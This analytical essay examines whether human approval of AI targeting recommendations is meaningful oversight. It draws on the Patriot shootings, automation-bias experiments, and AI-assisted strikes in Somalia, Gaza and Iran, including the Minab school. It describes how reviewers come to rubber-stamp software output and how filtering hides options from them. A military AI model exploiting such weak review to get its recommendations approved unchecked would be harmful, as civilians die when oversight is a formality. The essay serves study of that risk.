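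Suppose an analyst used to classify 200 vehicles a day, 180 of them easy. Software now handles the easy ones and sends her the 20 hard ones, so she no longer sees the ordinary lorries that taught her what an unusual one looks like. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise automated plants had usually run them by hand and still had the skills, and she worried that their successors would not. A headquarters could similarly get good results from a target recommender for years, until the analysts who learned the job without it retire.

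People also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An officer who first learns of the missile truck from the approval request, with two minutes left, hasn't had time to do this.

Checking the software's work is also a problem, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". A force buys software because it weighs more evidence than an analyst can, and does so faster, but then asks the analyst to confirm that it did this correctly. She can't follow the steps in the time available, so she can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

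Bainbridge's argument is too pessimistic for some kinds of review. Wood and Rebera imagine security software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who checks the video sees that he has no weapon, so the mistake goes no further. She can catch it without knowing how the software works because she has evidence of her own. Bainbridge's argument applies fully when a reviewer sees only a score. She also gave no estimate of how often supervisors fail, so her paper explains why approval might be a formality but doesn't show that it usually is.

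Bainbridge ended by suggesting that operators of the most reliable automated systems may need the most training, because they get the fewest chances to practise. The US Army did the opposite with the operators of its Patriot air-defence missiles.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot launches only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where friendly aircraft also flew, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic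 missiles left too little time for anything else.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed.

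Commanders responded by adding a human check. Crews left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

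The officer had the authority to hold fire and a procedure designed to make him think first. He did not know or did not remember what his order would do. An Army board later recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, blamed equipment as well as people. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had worked very poorly, and batteries received little of the data from other radars. Patriot was also designed and operated for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days it engaged nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage.

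By those numbers, a very reliable machine can still give an officer bad advice. Two fatal mistakes in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000. But real missiles were so rare that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew would have felt safe knowing how rarely the system misidentified an aircraft, but they needed to know how often it was wrong when it recommended firing.

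The Army had not prepared crews to challenge the system. Hawley reports a culture of "trusting the system without question", training by rote drills, and inexperienced people in key posts. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. Bainbridge had predicted this loss of skill.

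Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had some interest in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the Army for teaching operators to trust the software too much, and the Army's own board criticised the drills. Hawley concludes that a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one, regardless of the rules on human control. In his experience, people thought "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet those rules.

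### Experiments with advice from AI

The Patriot crews showed automation bias by following a machine more than its accuracy warranted. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice, which can be just as deadly. An officer can kill the passengers on a bus by ignoring a correct warning about the bus or by believing a false report of a launcher.

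Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both mistakes among 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to say whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds.

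In most rounds, an adviser then made a suggestion, and participants could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at reviewing its recommendations.

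The evidence about the most experienced people is weaker than it looks, because a high experience score mostly meant that someone had used or programmed such software and heard a lot about it. Questions on how AI works made up a fifth of the score, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered them correctly. Someone with a high score may still not know when a program for recognising launchers fails.

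For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see all three features and so check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
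|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds analysed, all with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to follow the AI's correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent appear to be shares of all these rounds, including those with good advice. The last row covers only rounds with bad advice and is adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Its margins of error are about four percentage points for the cadets and three for the public. On either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

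The reason for the gap between the public and the cadets is much less clear. Each question had only two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to an answer. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but those scores are a crude measure of effort. The public also took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching helped, but admit that they can't prove it. Their analysis gives that explanation little support, because participants who knew more about AI were not significantly less likely to follow bad advice.

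The figures on algorithm aversion need even more caution. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. They say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the number analysed. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept her answer was counted as averse, and the experiment can't show how common aversion is. Kahn and colleagues also call the Vincennes a clear example of aversion, but Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner.

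The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested, whether it was a person or an AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer who trusts the label as the cadets did depends on the testing being sound.

Real reviewers would probably do worse than these participants. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, which gave people a reason to stay alert. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with aids that were consistently accurate. Participants also had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas a targeting program usually shows its recommendation first. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which a person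 overlooks something because the machine raised no alert.

### How many errors get through

Even careful reviewers need time. Suppose ten people each spend 12 hours reviewing recommendations without a break, for a total of 7,200 minutes. If the software sends them 1,000 recommendations, they have 7.2 minutes for each, and if it sends 5,000, 86 seconds. At the hourly pace the Army hopes to reach with Maven, they would have 36 seconds. Journalists have reported even shorter reviews in Gaza.

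Time helps only if reviewers use it to find mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers catch 30 of them and approve the rest. They then approve 970 strikes, of which 70, or 7.2 percent, are wrong, compared with 10 percent without review. The reviewers sign every order but change the outcome in 30 cases. Those cases may involve many lives, so the review is worth having, but most of what determines who gets hit happens before it.

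Reviewers who try harder to catch errors may also reject more good recommendations. Suppose they stop 30 wrong strikes but also turn down a tenth of the 900 correct recommendations, which is 90 strikes. An officer should accept that trade only if he thinks hitting a civilian truck is more than three times as bad as failing to destroy a launcher. The headquarters would record 120 refusals, which would look like vigilance even though three quarters of them were mistakes.

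### Choices the officer never sees

These sums hold only if the right answer is among the options in front of the reviewer. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, points out in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that it may not be. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which an officer sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In a triage trap, the software has removed the other targets before the officer looks, so she can only approve what is left.

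This happens most simply when the program leaves something out. If it shows only vehicles that score above 80 percent, a launcher under a camouflage net that scores 60 never appears. The officer may also never learn that the truck on her screen could be a decoy, or that she could have waited for it to return to its depot. Talbert describes an exercise in which he played on the enemy side and his team's AI searched hotel camera feeds for a man. The man left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The program ranked that camera's feed low and promoted others where its confidence was higher. After another sensor suggested the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk.

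Ranking can have nearly the same effect. Suppose software lists 40 trucks by how closely they resemble a launcher, and an officer has time to examine only the first ten. If the software listed them by how soon they were likely to drive away, she would examine a different ten. She still decides about the trucks she examines, but whoever chose the sort order has in effect decided about the other 30.

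Framing affects how she judges the options she does see. "85 percent likely to be a launcher" and "about one in seven of these is something else" describe the same truck, but she is more likely to ask what else it could be if she reads the second. Talbert adds that if an officer needs five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, she will tend to approve.

Talbert supports his argument with the exercise and with contested reports from Gaza, but gives no figures for how often filtering removes good options. Analysts filter too, but one badly chosen threshold in software hides the same kind of vehicle from every headquarters that uses it. A force can also keep a record of everything the software discarded, which it can't do for what a tired analyst failed to notice.

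Checking such a record takes more work than people may expect. Suppose the software discards 9,000 vehicles, and a reviewer examines 300 of them at random and finds no launcher. Under statisticians' "rule of three", the true share of launchers could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. As many as 90 of the discarded vehicles could therefore be launchers.

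### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Adding reviewers and capping the pace both give people more time to review each recommendation, and a headquarters can calculate how much. There is less evidence about how many more errors people find with that time. A person who has six more minutes but the same misleading information may find none.

Having two people review each recommendation has a similar weakness. If each independently catches 30 percent of the errors, 49 out of every 100 errors get past both. But two officers who look at the same blurred image will tend to make the same mistake. In the worst case, they miss exactly the same errors, and 70 get through.

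An independent second source is more promising, because it can reveal errors that reviewers would miss however long they studied the first. If a different sensor exposed 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and the reviewers caught 30 percent of the rest, 28 would pass. That assumes the sensor works and someone checks it. The Tornado's identification equipment was supposed to be such a source, but it failed. The case for second sources rests more on reasoning and on accidents than on controlled trials.

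Some experimental evidence supports deliberate delay, depending on how people use it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI. Some saw its suggestion straight away, with an explanation. Others had to wait for it, ask for it or make their own choice before seeing it. Those in the second group followed wrong suggestions less often, but liked these designs less. Talbert proposes similar steps for targeting. Analysts would record their own judgement before seeing the software's confidence score, and whoever approves a strike would state in one sentence why the target qualifies. He has not tested these steps, and he warns that people under pressure will find ways to avoid them.

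The standby rule for Patriot launchers shows how a delay can fail as a safeguard. It gave the officer a pause but no new information, and it relied on a control that he misunderstood. Afterwards the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission. Hawley notes that getting permission often takes too long against ballistic missiles, so the new rule protected aircraft largely by making Patriot useless.

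Training on known errors also has some support. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had students run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more than those who had only been told it might fail, but many still checked too little. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing situations with surprises. The Army changed some of its training, but in a 2006 test crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft. Hawley saw the same narrow drills as before, so this is evidence against limited retraining more than against training itself.

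A headquarters could also plant errors in the daily work, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners watch. If staff mix 200 recommendations they know are wrong with the real ones over several weeks, and reviewers catch 60, the catch rate is 30 percent, give or take about six points. Staff would need a reliable way to remove any planted target that a reviewer approved. Conklin and colleagues propose a milder measure that requires people to periodically examine cases the software would normally handle alone, but they have not tested it.

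Bainbridge warned that operators who meet too many artificial failures stop trusting the machine. Telling reviewers which errors were planted might help. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. For an analyst, that would mean classifying some vehicles without the software, which would maintain her skills and show whether she still has them.

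### A test for real approval

The person who approves a recommendation really decides only if they have enough time, information and competence to recognise a bad one, and the practical power to refuse it. A headquarters can check each of these conditions.

| Condition | What the approver needs | Evidence that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | As long as a careful review of that kind of target takes | Reviewers catch far fewer planted errors at the normal pace than without a deadline |
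| Information | The underlying evidence, a source independent of the software, and the main alternatives | The screen shows only a score and an image that the software chose |
| Competence | The skill to tell good recommendations from bad, and knowledge of what each control does | Reviewers miss most planted errors, or refuse so many good recommendations that the review does more harm than good |
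| Power to refuse | A refusal that stops the strike and does not damage a career | Officers must justify refusals but not approvals, or superiors routinely overrule them |

The share of recommendations that officers refuse is a quick first check. If tests show that 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and officers refuse 1 percent, then they are approving at least 90 percent of the wrong ones, even if every refusal is correct. A high refusal rate proves much less, since officers may be refusing correct recommendations.

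The person who approves a recommendation decides only if all four conditions are met. The officer in the F/A-18 case had the authority to wait, but he had a false track on his screen and did not realise that his order would fire a missile. An experienced analyst with ten minutes and excellent video does not decide either if her commander overrules every refusal.

The test has no universal pass mark, because how many wrong strikes a state will tolerate to stop more launchers is a moral and political judgement. The answer may differ between a ship under attack and a house full of people. But a force that knows its officers can't meet these conditions should stop counting their approval as the safeguard. It should treat the system as one that acts on orders given in advance, and set limits as strict as it would if nobody approved each strike.

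## What AI targeting has done in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

When software finds targets faster, a force can use the time saved to check each target for longer or to strike more targets. American forces used such software in Somalia from December 2017 and in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and Israeli forces used it in Gaza. Outsiders have counted strikes and deaths in all three campaigns, but they have had to piece together what the software did, and how carefully people reviewed its output, from leaks, interviews and official remarks.

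### Somalia

In December 2017 Project Maven's first algorithms reached Baledogle, a Somali airfield where American special forces were stationed, according to the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who published a book on the project in 2026. Namir Shabibi built an investigation around that date, which Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published with the news site The Intercept on 18 November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Iraq. Manson adds that mistakes carried less operational risk there, but they were no less dangerous for Somalis under the drones.

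Airwars compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from the other three.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
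| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The Pentagon has not published how long officers spent reviewing each target, but the rules for approving strikes had loosened before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof about who could be a target "changed dramatically". *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that the Pentagon moved approval out of the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes.

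Palantir, which took over much of the Maven work after Google withdrew in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Their article includes no response from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. The military has acknowledged some individual deaths. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), an internal inquiry accepted that a 2018 drone strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child, but found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures.

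### Why the rise in Somalia does not show that Maven caused it

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which explains 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Maven could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, by finding more people to attack and by misidentifying some of them. The looser rules could have done the same, since an officer who no longer needs near certainty will approve more strikes and riskier ones. Shabibi also mentions that the military came to use private contractors more.

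The two causes are harder to separate because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so more than a third of the "before" period already fell under the new rules. Comparing those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be better, since the rules were much the same in both, although nine months may contain too few strikes to show much.

With so few strikes, the increase could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by roughly six percentage points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points. The count is also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries' forces operate in Somalia, and that researchers can easily attribute another country's strike to the United States. They can also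 miss a covert American one.

More recent figures suggest that political decisions have a large effect on the number of strikes. Oladipo counts 144 strikes in the first year of Trump's second term, more than half the total for his first term. The yearly rate at least doubled, even though American forces already had Maven for most of the first term.

Researchers cannot isolate Maven's effect without knowing which strikes it contributed to, information the Pentagon rarely discloses and may not always have. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when journalists asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Without such records, supporters cannot show that Maven protected civilians either. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and that part of his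 conclusion is sound.

One strike in his investigation does have a reported link to Maven, though it took place in Syria. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American sensors were pointed at his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat lost an arm, and the two friends driving him home from an olive press died. The American military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

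If Shabibi's account is right, the software found something that busy people had overlooked, which is what proponents of the volume argument expect it to do. But detecting a vehicle was easier than establishing who was in it, and the commander still had to judge that during a raid. According to Manson's book *Project Maven*, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions. Even a more accurate detector would not have shown that the people in the vehicle were three men on their way home from work.

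### Gaza

Most public knowledge of Israel's targeting software comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who interviewed anonymous intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. In November 2023 he described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb. In April 2024 he described Lavender, which rates people from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family home.

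A former head of the Israeli military said that analysts might produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, while the Gospel produced 100 a day, according to The Conversation's *Israel's AI can produce 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza*. The figures are not directly comparable, because an analyst's target may have involved much more research. The military said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it averaged little more than 100 a day. Abraham's sources said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the later war.

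By their account, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man, because the armed wings have no women. He called himself a stamp of approval. Officers also said that superiors shouted at them to produce more targets.

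If the 90 percent held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. The true number could be higher or lower, because it depended on where commanders set the threshold and whom they counted as a member. The officers said that when commanders defined membership broadly, Lavender began to include police and civil defence workers.

The Israeli military denied much of this, telling The Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. But in a public lecture in February 2023, an officer from Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence service, explained how his team used data on known Hamas members to find others, though he also said that people made the decisions. The main remaining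 disagreement is over how thoroughly analysts checked the names, which only the military's own records could settle.

Language software also caused mistakes. In an interview with Democracy Now!, the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf described a program that confused an Arabic word for a payment with one for a weapon, an error that put people on a targeting list. Someone caught the mistake, but Khlaaf expects officers under time pressure to miss others. In 2025, the Associated Press reported a very similar case, which an Israeli officer had noticed only by chance.

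Later reporting supports Abraham's account of the rules for harming civilians, in which commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter. In December 2024 The New York Times, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The limit for most strikes in earlier wars was far lower. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said that its forces obeyed the law.

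In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that, as of that May, listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17 percent of the deaths. The database would leave out fighters whom Israel could not name, and the military disputed the figures. No one separated deaths in strikes that used Lavender from other deaths.

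### Software and rules in Gaza

A rule that permits many bystander deaths can lead to far more civilian deaths than inaccurate targeting software. Suppose a force bombs 100 men at home, ten of them wrongly identified, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 people who are not fighters. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 of those people. Limiting bystander deaths to one per strike would save 400, even with the same flawed software, though the force would probably have to give up some strikes or wait for the men to leave home.

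Still, the software made the rule matter more. A commander who will accept 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter does limited damage if his staff know where only 50 junior fighters live. With thousands of names, and an alert whenever one of the men goes home, he can apply the same rule night after night. The effects of a longer list and a looser rule multiply. If a force attacks everyone on a list that is ten times as long, and each strike kills five times as many bystanders, bystander deaths rise fiftyfold. Either change alone would have led to far fewer deaths, so no fixed share of the total can be attributed to the software.

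The evidence about the rules is stronger than the evidence about the software. The account of the rules is based on military records and many interviews, and the military has conceded the main point. The reports of 20-second reviews and a 10 percent error rate come from a few anonymous officers, and no independent researcher has examined Lavender.

### Iran

In the American war with Iran, the Maven Smart System ran Claude, a language model from Anthropic. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* says the two together helped generate and rank targets. American officials confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026).

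GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), drawing on an interview with Manson, reports that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 with them. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that by the war's 32nd day, the Trump administration said American forces had struck 11,000 targets.

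That is about 340 strikes a day. If Maven handled 5,000 targets a day throughout, it processed about 15 for each one that American forces hit. In that case, a shortage of possible targets probably didn't slow the campaign, and a faster program would have done little to speed it up. But "process" could mean anything from plotting a known site on a map to recommending a strike, so the comparison is rough.

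Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Palantir sells Maven, and Sankar did not say how much of the checking other people did.

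Admiral Brad Cooper promised that humans would make the final decisions. He also said the AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", in remarks quoted in CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*. That speed matters much more against an Iranian missile truck, which can move, than against a building.

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. This looks like automation bias, though he would also accept many targets if the program were accurate. He is one soldier, and accepting a possible target does not order a strike. Other people may still review it, but their review is less useful if they assume that he has already checked.

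### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 children. Other counts range from just over 150 to more than 175. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces.

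In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people for the strike on an Iranian school, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They thought the compound had come from a target list that analysts had built over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Albergotti suggests that software comparing old and new images might have caught the change, but his sources did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

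By October, Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. This finding and the earlier account can both be true. Analysts may have left an old entry uncorrected for years, and officers may then have relied on the fused data to alert them to any error. A system that combines 179 feeds can make an outdated entry look well supported. But "over-reliance" could also mean that AI had replaced a manual check or had ranked the compound too highly, and it is unclear from the published accounts which of these happened.

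Officials have explained little. Trump first blamed Iran, and in June he said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. Democratic lawmakers wrote to Pete Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target, Common Dreams reported. In October, officials said the inquiry had been almost complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release.

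Other strikes besides the one on Minab also killed civilians. Ryan Costello of the National Iranian American Council lists a sports hall hit hours later, a family home on Qeshm Island and a wedding party at which five people died. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports at least 1,332 civilian deaths by 6 March. No published record shows how many of those deaths were in strikes that AI helped to plan.

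### The Washington hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House of Representatives body that cannot pass laws, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The five witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so nobody there could produce figures on review times or rejected targets. The commission also added documents to its record, including Abraham's article on Lavender and a New York Times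 report from August about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians.

Those two documents concern different kinds of system. A treaty on autonomous weapons might cover the drone, but the definition under discussion at the UN requires a single system to both select and strike a target. According to Bot Mutiny, that would exclude Maven, and it would exclude Lavender for the same reason. Governments could therefore agree on a treaty and still have no specific rules for the software used in all three campaigns.

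### More checking or more strikes

If a force had used the time saved by AI to check targets more carefully, its reviews would have become longer, officers would have rejected more bad targets, or more staff would have worked on protecting civilians. The known facts mostly suggest the opposite, though the evidence is much stronger for Gaza than for Somalia.

| | Pace of strikes | Evidence on checking |
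|---|---|---|
| Somalia | From one every 11 days to one every five | No review times published; looser standards and lower-level approval from 2017 |
| Gaza | From about 100 a day in 2014 to about 430 in late 2023 | About 20 seconds per name, by one officer's account; the military says analysts check independently |
| Iran | About 340 a day in the first month | Review of planned targets a day or two ahead; investigators reportedly found over-reliance on AI |

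A faster pace doesn't prove that anyone checked targets less. A force that saves enough time can strike more often and still review each target for longer. Leaders also decide how many targets to hit for reasons unrelated to software, such as the aims of the war and the number of aircraft available. The figures don't include staff hours, which are needed to test for the rebound that critics predict.

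Haste is a poor explanation for the harm in Somalia. Officers approved a strike every five days, so they had time to look closely at most of them, even if a few targets were about to disappear. According to a review of Manson's book in Inside Story, Maven's founders mainly wanted to prevent deaths among soldiers and seem to have given little attention to civilian casualties.

The most direct evidence from the United States is about staffing. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key people who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The assistant could help a small team find reports of harm, but if the Pentagon had wanted to use the time saved for better checks, it would have moved people into this work.

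More checking would have been feasible. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check Lavender's 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending 20 minutes on each name would have taken about 50 officers a month. In Iran, searching public sources for ten minutes on each of 2,000 planned targets would have taken 42 people one working day. By Albergotti's account, such a search could have found the school, though it would not have caught every error.
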